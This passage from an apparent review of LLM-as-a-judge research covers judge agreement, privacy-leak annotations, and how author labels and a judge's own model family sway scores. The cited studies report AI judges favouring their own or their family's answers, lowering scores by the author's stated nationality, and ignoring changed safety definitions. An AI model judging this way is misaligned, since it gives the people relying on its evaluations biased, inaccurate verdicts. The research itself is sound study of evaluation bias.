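Tamber and colleagues report neither raw agreement nor how often the judges flagged leaks without the annotations. This matters because kappa can rise just because the verdicts become more evenly balanced, as in the shop's two weeks of replies. If the annotations made all the judges flag more leaks, part of the rise in kappa could have happened without the judges disagreeing any less often.

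### Agreement with the researchers' own labels

To check whether the judges also became more accurate, the researchers carefully labeled 30 test scenarios themselves. The judges scored the 60 reference responses from these scenarios under three conditions:

- A: no annotations
- B: the other reference response, with its annotations
- C: both reference responses with their annotations, including those on the response that the judge is scoring

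The table gives kappa with the researchers' labels, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Leaks: A, B, C | Omissions: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33, 0.46, 0.58 | 0.19, 0.41, 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43, 0.49, 0.58 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59, 0.67, 0.59 | 0.31, 0.45, 0.49 |
| Average | 0.45, 0.54, 0.59 | 0.29, 0.37, 0.47 |
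| Majority of the annotators | 0.62 | 0.39 |

On average, more annotations brought the judges closer to the researchers. By contrast, when Han and Kim rewrote a rubric for SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. A likely reason for the difference is that the new information in *PrivacyAlign* came from people, so it moved the judges toward a human reading rather than one they happened to share.

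A kappa based on 60 responses has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Comparisons between conditions are more precise because each condition uses the same responses, but a change of a few hundredths for one judge still means little.

Condition B is closer to how people would use such a judge, since new responses have no annotations of their own. Under B, all four judges improved on leaks, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improved on omissions.

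### Why omissions stay harder

The annotators agreed about omissions only slightly more often than chance would predict. Two annotators gave the same verdict 75.8% of the time on omissions and 78.4% on leaks, but kappa was only 0.12 for omissions, compared with 0.56 for leaks. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in only 16.5% of responses.

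The rarity of omissions raises chance agreement to about 72%, but it does not show that the annotators agreed on which responses had omissions. The reported figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission in a response, a second did so only about 27% of the time, compared with about 81% for leaks.

One cause is that the annotators saw the story, the request and the two responses, but not the agent's memories or search results. They could therefore notice a missing detail mainly when the other response contained it. The judges had the memories and search results, so they could find omissions that no annotator could have flagged, and the annotations gave them no guidance on those. People also differ over how useful a detail must be before leaving it out counts as a fault.

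Even with annotations, the judges still agreed less on omissions than on leaks. Rarity does not explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on average flagged leaks in about 27% of responses from six commercial models and omissions in about 28%. These are probably the same responses as in the comparison of judges. If so, the two judges disagreed on leaks in about 13% of responses and on omissions in about 20%.

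### A shared threshold or a shared answer

The annotations may have given the judges a shared threshold for how sensitive a detail must be before disclosing it counts as a leak, or they may have given every judge the same answer to copy.

Direct copying can't explain the higher agreement between judges, because nobody had annotated the new responses. Condition B also rules it out, because average kappa with the researchers' labels rose even though the annotations on the response being scored were hidden from the judge.

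Condition C allows judges to copy the annotators, and the results on leaks look somewhat like copying. The four judges' kappas ranged from 0.33 to 0.59 without annotations but only from 0.58 to 0.62 in condition C, close to the annotators' own 0.62. GPT-5.5 did worse in C than in B, which would happen if it had adopted some of the annotators' mistakes. On omissions, however, all four judges in C matched the researchers better than the annotators' majority did, so they did more than repeat the majority's labels.

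Judges could still copy from annotations in a subtler way when the responses they judge are new. All responses to a scenario draw on the same search results, so they often leak the same details. When Claude Opus 4.7 answered the ration request, it included the same medical notes that the annotator had marked in the reference response. A judge that has read the annotation only has to check whether those notes appear again. Judges that did this would share a list of forbidden details for one scenario, not a general threshold for privacy. Researchers could test which one the judges share by showing them annotations from other scenarios, since only a general threshold would carry over.

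The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the annotations, because the prompt without them leaves out the reference responses too. Reading two other responses may help a judge even without annotations, especially in spotting omissions, since another response can contain the missing detail. Testing a prompt with the reference responses but no annotations would show how much the responses contribute.

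Examples can also change how often a judge gives a particular verdict, regardless of what they teach. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. It judged the same answers each time, but with different sets of four worked examples in its prompt. On one dataset, the judge accepted 55–58% of answers when no more than two of the examples showed an accepted answer, and 86% when three did. People accepted 56.5%, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with them (kappa) was no higher with three accepted examples than with fewer.

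Only one set of examples produced this jump, and it also had a different mix of questions. A set with three rejected answers did not have the opposite effect. Still, annotators flagged 57.6% of reference responses in the *PrivacyAlign* training set, so the judges read many examples of leaks, which could have shifted them all in the same direction. Shuffling the annotators' labels among the responses would test this, because it would keep the balance of labels but break their connection to the responses.

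### A document that made answers less consistent

More information can also make a model less consistent. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, asked models 60 yes/no questions about drug interactions and side effects in HIV treatment. The study measured self-agreement in the same way, although the models answered questions instead of scoring texts. Each model answered every question five times, first without extra material and then with one of six documents attached, such as treatment guidelines or a paper on drug interactions.

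Self-agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.96 to 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B, both 2024 models. This may be because a model returns to the same answer when it works from memory, but may rely on a different passage each time it reads a long document.

However, other things changed besides the document. The new prompt asked for a brief explanation, which could make the answers vary more. GPT-4o also apparently went from receiving 30 questions at a time in a chat window to receiving them in separate requests. Llama's fall is the better evidence, because its answers came from separate requests both times.

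The documents did not clearly improve the answers either. Kappa with the reference answers went from 0.39 to 0.33 for GPT-4o and from 0.15 to 0.18 for Llama. But the reference answers are a poor guide to correctness, because the same two models wrote them. One reference answer was that adding atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, would not raise a patient's risk of muscle disease, since it does not interact with the patient's HIV drug. That leaves out the risk from atorvastatin itself.

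Prosperi and colleagues do not report how well the two models agreed with each other when the documents were attached. By the square-root rule given earlier, lower self-agreement reduces the highest possible kappa between them from about 0.86 to 0.73. Their kappa without documents was only 0.44, so a document could still have brought them closer.

### Whether judges use what they receive

Information can affect agreement only if the judges use it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 judges classify requests to chatbots as safe or unsafe. One set contained 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, which were probably missing from many of the judges' training data. The judges received a correct explanation of the new term, an explanation that belonged to a different request, or no explanation.

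Correct explanations raised the judges' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on average, although Qwen3 did slightly worse with them. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. In a second set of requests, in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words, which suggests that explanations affect verdicts mainly when a judge has little information about the subject.

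A judge can reasonably keep its verdict. One request asks why people online keep writing "learn Chinese", which sports fans say to a failing player who might end up in a Chinese league. No judge changed its verdict after reading the explanation, but the request seems harmless with or without it.

The judges' limited response to new definitions of "unsafe" is more worrying. Alloula and colleagues changed the definition, for example so that any mention of sexual content was unsafe and any mention of self-harm was safe. The new definitions required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual set, but they changed only about 5%. Most of the judges applied an unfamiliar rule almost perfectly when the prompt defined only ball sports as unsafe. They seem to have difficulty when a rule conflicts with what they learned about safety in training.

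When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, but they did not always become more accurate. With one stricter definition, their accuracy on the multilingual set fell from 68% to 49% when they scored chatbots' responses as well as the requests.

The study did not measure agreement between judges, but its results show how agreement could mislead. Suppose two of the shop's judges agree on all 100 replies, and a new rule should change 15 of the verdicts. If both judges ignore the rule, they still agree on every reply, and both get 15 wrong. If one judge applies the rule to 12 of the 15 and the other applies it to only 3 of those 12, agreement falls to 91%, even though both judges are more accurate. Judges could realistically differ in this way, because GPT-5.2 was consistently among those that adapted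 most to new definitions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least.

### When more information raises agreement

Added information is most likely to raise agreement when it answers a question that the rubric and the text leave open. The model answer in the Thai bar exam did this by giving every judge the correct outcome. Knowing who wrote a text usually doesn't help answer any question in the rubric.

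Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) provide further evidence in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, although they measured the judges' agreement with people rather than with one another. They gave 10 judges short or detailed prompts for rating sentences. Detailed instructions and examples left alpha with human ratings at about 0.96 for sentiment, but raised it from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity, on which people agreed less with one another. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the sentiment ratings had little room to improve.

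The judges must also use the information, and to a similar extent. They can easily apply a note that names a leaked detail, but a rule that contradicts their training may change only some judges' verdicts.

Finally, the information should add little that judges could interpret differently. A short note about one response is less open to interpretation than a set of treatment guidelines. This may also explain why, in *ResearchRubrics*, brief examples in a rubric brought a judge closer to experts, while a model's longer additions moved it further away.

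If the shop's judges disagree about vague reassurances, the shop should show them a few examples that the manager has marked, each with a one-line reason, instead of its full terms and conditions. The terms would help more if the judges disagreed about which refunds the shop allows. In either case, the manager should test the judges on marked replies they haven't seen, because judges that all read the same mistaken example may agree on a wrong answer.

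## Telling judges who wrote a text

Suppose employees write some of the shop's replies and the chatbot writes the rest. The judges may learn who wrote each reply from a file name or a line in the prompt. This shouldn't affect the scores, because a promise that breaks the shop's terms is equally bad whoever makes it. To test whether judges ignore the author, researchers give them the same text under different labels, some of them false. Any change in the scores then comes from the label and not from the real author's style, which a judge might favor even without a label.

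### Endorsing a text and agreeing with another judge

Studies of author labels use "agreement" in two ways. It can mean endorsement, which is how far a judge agrees with what a text states, and which the judge might rate from 0 to 100. It can also mean inter-judge agreement, which is how closely two judges' scores for the same text match.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average endorsement | Gap between the judges |
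|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author named | 80 | 82 | 81 | 2 |
| A label that lowers both scores equally | 60 | 62 | 61 | 2 |
| A label that lowers one score much more | 60 | 30 | 45 | 30 |

Both labels lower endorsement, but only the second makes the judges disagree. A label that lowered only the higher of two scores would bring the scores closer together.

### Statements attributed to a person from China

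Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, from mask rules to the war in Gaza. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large Mistral model. Each model then rated how much it agreed with all 4,800 statements in ten rounds, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One round named no author. The other nine attributed the statements to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

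When no author was named, average endorsement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Germani and Spitale call this "inter-model agreement", but it measures how much one model endorses another's statements. The models had written what they considered the right position on each topic, and these positions were mostly moderate and similar.

High endorsement limits how far judges can differ. If two judges each average 95 out of 100, the average gap between their scores for the same statement can be at most 10 points, because each averages only 5 points below the maximum. But they may still object to different statements, in which case a chance-corrected measure such as kappa would be close to zero. If both averages fell to 60, the average gap could be anything from 0 to 80 points, so a fall in endorsement allows more disagreement but doesn't show that any exists.

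When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, endorsement fell for all four models. Across all topics, it fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza, the models reacted very differently.

| Judge | Change in endorsement, compared with no author |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
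| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

This looks more like the 60 and 30 in the example than the 60 and 62. The label lowered DeepSeek's average by about 22 points relative to o3-mini's, which widened the gap between them unless DeepSeek's average had started at least 11 points higher. Such a lead is unlikely, because DeepSeek gave Grok 2's statements on Taiwan an average of only 56 when no author was named.

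The evidence on inter-judge agreement is only indirect, because Germani and Spitale report no kappa, alpha or correlation between judges under any label. The University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, goes further, describing agreement between the models as "substantially reduced" once a source appeared and sometimes disappearing completely. The figures make this plausible for politics but don't establish it for the other topics. On the environment, for example, the Chinese label had no visible effect. Germani and Spitale have released all the ratings, so anyone could settle the question by computing alpha between the four judges for each label.

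The judges' explanations suggest why the label mattered. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement in favor of publicly funded healthcare 95 from "a person" and 0 from "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system. Both judges apparently scored how well the opinion fitted the author's country, although the prompt asked how far they themselves agreed. Judges that score this way will disagree with judges that don't, even if they have the same view of Taiwan.

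Germani and Spitale suggest that the models learned to expect people to hold their government's position, or that later training taught them to follow official positions on sensitive topics. The first explanation fits the American example better, since Grok 2 had no obvious reason to defer to American health policy. It also fits the results on Gaza, where DeepSeek's endorsement rose by 1.2 points with the Chinese label and fell by 1.5 points with the American one.

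### Human and AI authors

Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model changed each judge's average by less than one point. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026; first posted in October 2025) found much larger effects when models judged literary style.

Researchers used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in many styles, such as a sonnet, science fiction or Cockney dialect. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 13 models and 556 people chose which of the two better matched the style. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped. In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with versions that the same 14 models had written. The table shows how often judges chose the AI-written passage.

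| Labels | People | 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 14 models, passages by all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

In Haverals and Martin's first experiment, all 13 models favored whichever passage was labeled as human-written. They measured the effect with Cohen's h, a standardized difference between two proportions, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. The effect was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 to 1.50 for individual models.

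The effect was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" as with the original label, which named Queneau and so could have conveyed his fame as well as the fact that he was human. It persisted when the labels were "an award-winning AI" and "a human". Turning off the models' randomness did not change it.

The labels also changed the reasons models gave. With true labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human-written Cockney passage as a deep commitment to the accent. With the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". GPT-4's Cockney passage won 9 of 39 comparisons under its true label and 35 of 39 when labeled as human-written.

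Haverals and Martin did not measure how often the models agreed with one another, but a shared bias like this can raise agreement. Suppose half the pairs have true labels and half have swapped ones. Two models that cannot tell good style from bad choose the AI passage at the average rates for each kind, 29.8% and 64.1%, but otherwise choose at random. Kappa between them would be about 0.12 instead of 0. In a dataset that mixes human and AI labels, some of the agreement between judges may come from the labels rather than the texts.

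### "Your own" work and a named model

When a text is labeled "written by Claude", for example, Claude may favor it as its own, and any judge may respond to Claude's reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favor itself and Gemini to mark itself down, although both may only have been reacting to the names.

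Chae and colleagues removed the influence of reputation by telling judges only that an item was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". To remove the influence of style, they used sets of 20 story elements that ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had picked from the same 200 prewritten sentences. For each model, they formed 40 pairs, each matching one of its own sets with another model's set that it had scored almost equally without labels. The model then scored both sets in every pair under both labels, on four criteria from 1 to 7.

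The "your own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with "another language model". The increase was 0.57 points for how far the elements depend on one another, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling and 0.29 for coherence. All ten judges gave higher scores under "your own", by 0.19 to 0.65 points. Whether the judge had really made the selection had no detectable effect.

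The ten judges share this bias, but it would make them disagree if they received true labels, because "your own" applies to a different item for each judge. Compared with its scores without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 0.28 points more to sets labeled as its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 0.34 points less to sets labeled as another model's. If both scored one of Claude's sets, true labels would raise Claude's score relative to Gemini's by about 0.6 points. A bias toward human authors has the opposite effect, since all the judges see the same author as human.

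To check the result on ordinary texts, Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so a label can affect different criteria in opposite directions.

Germani and Spitale seem to have found the reverse, because three of their four models endorsed statements less when the prompt named the judging model as the author than when it named no author. But instead of "your own", their prompt used labels such as "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", which combine the judge's identity with a model's reputation and a country. They also compared a label with no label, whereas the 0.43 points are the difference between two labels.

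### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all four of the judges that Germani and Spitale used, and most of those in Haverals and Martin's study. The closest test on current models is Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026). Popov wrote four documents without AI help and had three judges score their writing from 0 to 10. Only the file name changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Chen.md". Each judge scored each document 152 times under each of six names. The table shows average changes in score from the neutral file name, calculated from Popov's reported comparisons.

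| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | The judge's own family | The two rival families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

A document scored at most 0.05 points lower under the name Chen than under the name Sergey. This drop is far smaller than those under the Chinese label in 2025, but the test was not a direct replication. A surname in a file name is a weaker cue than "a person from China", and none of Popov's documents concerned international politics.

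The judges reacted differently to the names of rival models, which raised Claude's scores by 0.28 and lowered Gemini's by 0.18. Claude gave higher scores with any author's name in the file name, including Sergey's and its own, so it may have been reacting to the absence of a name in the neutral version. Popov instead describes Claude as praising its rivals.

In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by the three model families. Compared with human names, AI labels lowered all three judges' scores by nearly the same amount (0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 points), so they did little to divide the judges. With the four human-written documents, the same comparison had lowered GPT's and Gemini's scores by 0.15 and 0.22 points but hardly changed Claude's.

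The effect on a single document can be much larger than the average. A rival's name raised Claude's score for an essay on Welsh chess by 0.77 points but lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11, while Gemini's score for the chess essay barely changed. The effect also depended on how the judge received the file name. When Popov put it in the prompt, Claude's name raised Claude's score for one document from 3.56 with no label to 4.25. When Claude opened an uploaded file instead, its name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

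Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that author labels had almost no effect on how models judged logic. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logical accuracy of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, on a scale from 1 to 5. The labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI, or one helped by the other, or named no author. No two labels produced significantly different scores, and the three models showed no sign of reacting differently to the labels. The models did differ in severity, with average scores for sound comments ranging from 2.85 for Claude to 3.59 for Gemini.

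The 505 people in the same study reacted strongly to the labels, rating fallacious comments about 3.4 when the label named a human author, with or without AI help, and between 2.4 and 2.6 otherwise. In Haverals and Martin's study, models were more biased than people. One reason for the difference may be that a fallacy is a definite error that judges can find, while two styles can be equally good. Haverals and Martin also showed judges a human label and an AI label side by side, whereas Nahar and colleagues showed one comment at a time.

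### Hiding the author or fixing the criteria

In most cases the shop could leave the author out of the prompt, so that a label can't affect the judge's score. The unlabeled conditions in these studies show what judges do without one. Popov suggests scrambling file names and other metadata before scoring, but did not test how well this works on real submissions. An author may still be recognizable from the text, and a few rubrics need the author's identity, for example to check whether an employee had the authority to offer a refund.

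The University of Zurich also advises scoring against set criteria. The version of its press release on idw, a German science news service, proposes a rubric covering evidence, logic, clarity and counterarguments. Germani and Spitale did not test such a rubric, and other studies show that criteria alone do not remove the label's effect. Chae and colleagues gave their judges four criteria, with written descriptions of the lowest and highest scores, and the label still changed the scores on all four.

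In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four older models, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score abstracts from five scientific fields on ten criteria. Two experiments added an invented CV for the first author, impressive in one and unimpressive in the other. A third attributed 1,000 abstracts to famous researchers. Despite the criteria, the scores shifted, sometimes up and sometimes down, and those from smaller models shifted less than those from larger ones. A larger model probably has more information about famous researchers, which could explain the difference when their names were used, but this explains less about the CVs, which were new to every model.

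Neither study compared the same judges with and without criteria, so criteria may still reduce the effect. That would fit the small effects in Nahar and colleagues' study, because their judges answered one narrow question. But a precise criterion helps only if the judge applies it. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models still chose that version in 64% of comparisons when it was labeled as human-written, but in 29% when it was labeled correctly, and GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving the letter out. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human-written, 18% of the time compared with 39%.

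The press release also recommends running the same request with and without the source, which is a direct test for bias. The shop would have to average over many replies, because the effects can be smaller than the ordinary variation between a judge's replies. Popov planned 152 runs per document and label to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

A second model is a less reliable check. According to the press release, it is a warning sign if two models diverge once a source appears. But models that agree may still share the bias, as all 13 did in Haverals and Martin's first experiment. Popov suggests averaging several judges, but this doesn't remove a bias they share either. Averaging would mostly cancel label effects of +0.28 on one judge and −0.18 on another, but when AI labels lower three judges' scores by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the average is still 0.12 too low.

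## Judging answers from one's own model family

A language model judge may score answers from its own model family higher because they resemble what it would have written, even when the author's name is hidden. This could happen if a shop's chatbot and one of its two judges both run on GPT models. Researchers call this bias self-preference when the judge and the author are the same model, and family preference when they are different models from one family. Both are hard to measure because a strong model's high ratings of its own answers may be accurate.

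### One answer, eight rankings

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked on a medical platform. The same models then acted as judges. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question in random order and without the models' names, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from first to eighth without ties.

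self-preference = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the author

Suppose the other seven judges rank an answer 3rd, 5th, 4th, 6th, 2nd, 5th and 3rd, for an average of 4. If the model that wrote the answer ranks it 2nd, that model's self-preference is +2 places. The score compares rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't get a higher self-preference score just because it writes well.

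On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favored their own answers.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
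| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The two middle columns are calculated from the reported win rates. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer above 89.5% of its seven competitors on average, so its average place was 1 + 7 × 0.105, or about 1.7.

The differences don't fairly rank the judges by bias. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers 2nd on average, so its self-preference could hardly have exceeded 1. A judge that ranks partly at random pulls every answer toward the middle of the list, which raises its own answers if they are weak. This could explain the +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers came last, but not the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges placed near the middle.

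A judge's preference for its own answers can show up in its rankings but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of their competitors, apparently because it marked other models' answers down even more.

Judges also favored answers from the other model in their family. On average, the two judges from a family placed that family's answers 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it does not isolate family preference. Combining it with the earlier average of 1.22 gives a rough estimate of each preference. Let *a* be how far a model raises its own answer, and *b* how far it raises its sibling's, both compared with the six judges from other families. Then (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The 1.22 average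 compares a model with all seven other judges, including its sibling, so a − b/7 = 1.22. The solution is about 1.4 places for a model's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's, which suggests that most of a model's preference for its own answers extends to its sibling's.

One way to correct a leaderboard is to ignore each model's vote for itself. This would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, but would not remove any boost Sol gets from GPT-5.6 Terra.

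None of this shows which judge is right. A model that knows about a new treatment guideline may follow it in its answer and then correctly reward that answer, while the other judges fail to recognize that it is correct. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

### Removing the rubric and revealing the names

The judges might have favored their own answers because the five criteria suited their style. To test this, Ansari and colleagues had them rank the same answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, with no criteria. Self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. Judges ordered 91.5% of answer pairs the same way with and without the criteria, and chose the same best answer 87.1% of the time.

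Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested only one rubric, with broad questions such as how useful a response is for clinical care. The judges also did not have to rank the answers by their scores. A rubric that listed the facts each answer should contain might work better.

Naming each answer's author made little difference either. On 200 questions, self-preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. The label "your own selection" raised scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but here the preference appeared without a label, so the judges were probably responding to the answers' style or content.

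The preference was smaller in simulated consultations, where each of the eight models played a doctor questioning a patient played by a Mistral model. Judges ranked their own consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

### How favoritism lowers agreement

Judges from different families favor different answers, so their rankings diverge. Suppose two judges would rank eight answers identically, except that each favors its own. The first moves its answer from fourth place to first, and the second moves its answer from fifth to second. Spearman's rho between their rankings falls from 1 to 0.69, and the two favored answers account for 96% of the squared differences in rank. If the favored answers instead started in fourth and sixth place and each judge moved its own up by only one place, rho would be 0.95. A preference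 as strong as the GPT judges' can cause serious disagreement, while one close to the average has a small effect.

Two judges from the same model family favor the same answers, so their shared preference doesn't make them disagree. If two judges come from different families, replacing one with a model from the other's family could raise agreement even if the scores became less fair.

Guo, He and Quan (2026) found in *Before Bringing It Up* that two judges disagreed more often about responses from one judge's own model family. The study examined how AI companions should use what they remember about a user. Five models each answered 80 messages twice, once with brief instructions and once with a detailed procedure for deciding which memories to mention. GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, a Claude model, then chose the better response in each of the 400 pairs or called a tie. Overall agreement between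 the judges was low (kappa = 0.34). When both chose a winner, they chose different ones in 19 of the 37 pairs written by GPT (51%) and in 51 of the 181 other pairs (28%).

Favoritism is not an obvious explanation, because the same model wrote both responses in each pair. A general preference for GPT's style would help both equally, unless the memory procedure made one response more typical of GPT than the other. Both judges also called more ties on GPT's pairs than on any other model's, so the two responses may have been unusually similar, and the judges' choices close to arbitrary when they did pick a winner.

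In one GPT pair, the user asked for help identifying which old habits they felt they were slipping back into. GPT-6 Pro chose the response that kept to the habits on record, while Fable chose the one that suggested further possibilities, such as a fear of bothering others. The judges seem to have disagreed about how much a companion should infer, rather than favoring a particular author.

A separate test gives better evidence of family preference. The two judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, and Guo and colleagues subtracted Fable's score from GPT-6 Pro's. The difference was 0.27 points higher on GPT's responses than on the rest, and 0.18 points lower on Claude's. Relative to the other judge, each one therefore favored its own family. But with only two judges, nobody can tell whether GPT-6 Pro scored GPT's responses too high or Fable scored them too low. Guo and colleagues found both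 patterns after the fact and say they cannot identify the cause.

### Separating favoritism from quality

Researchers often test for family preference by checking whether a judge scores its own family above others. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* that this test can be misleading. They used four older open model families, and each family's responses came from a different model than its judge. Each judge compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. A response earned one point if the judge chose it both times and half a point if the choice changed with the order. The table gives average points as percentages.

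| Family | Its own judge's support for it | Its own judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for it | Apparent preference | Corrected preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The apparent preference is the first column minus the second. The corrected preference is the first column minus the third, so it compares different judges on the same family's responses. By the corrected measure, the Qwen and Yi judges favored their families equally. The apparent preference makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look neutral because the other judges also liked Qwen's responses and disliked Yi's. It correlated at 0.95 with how good the panel thought each family was, so it mostly measured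 quality.

Judges from other families could all make the same mistakes about quality, so Awuni and colleagues also used human labels. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of responses without knowing their source, and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to a statistical model of the judges' choices did not reduce the family effect. However, the kappa between the two researchers was only 0.48, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

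Familiarity may explain much of the preference. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in a text, and on average the judges assigned about twice the probability to text from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference, because a judge may find good text more predictable and also prefer it for its quality.

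Family preference was not the main source of disagreement in this panel. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Counting these reversals as ties stops a preference for the first response from looking like family preference, but also hides any real family preference in those pairs.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to measure quality from the start. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored every answer on criteria such as helpfulness and completeness. The nine models then scored all the answers too. A regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score, divided the judges' scores into parts:

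judge's score = judge's usual level + weight × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

In the regression, the usual level accounts for a judge's severity, and the weight accounts for how closely the judge follows human opinion. Another term, omitted here, accounts for differences between criteria. In an example from the study, the usual level is zero, the weight is 0.8 and the bonus for a judge's own answers is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65, and the difference of 0.25 is self-preference. If people had scored the judge's own answer higher, the regression would have attributed part of the gap to quality.

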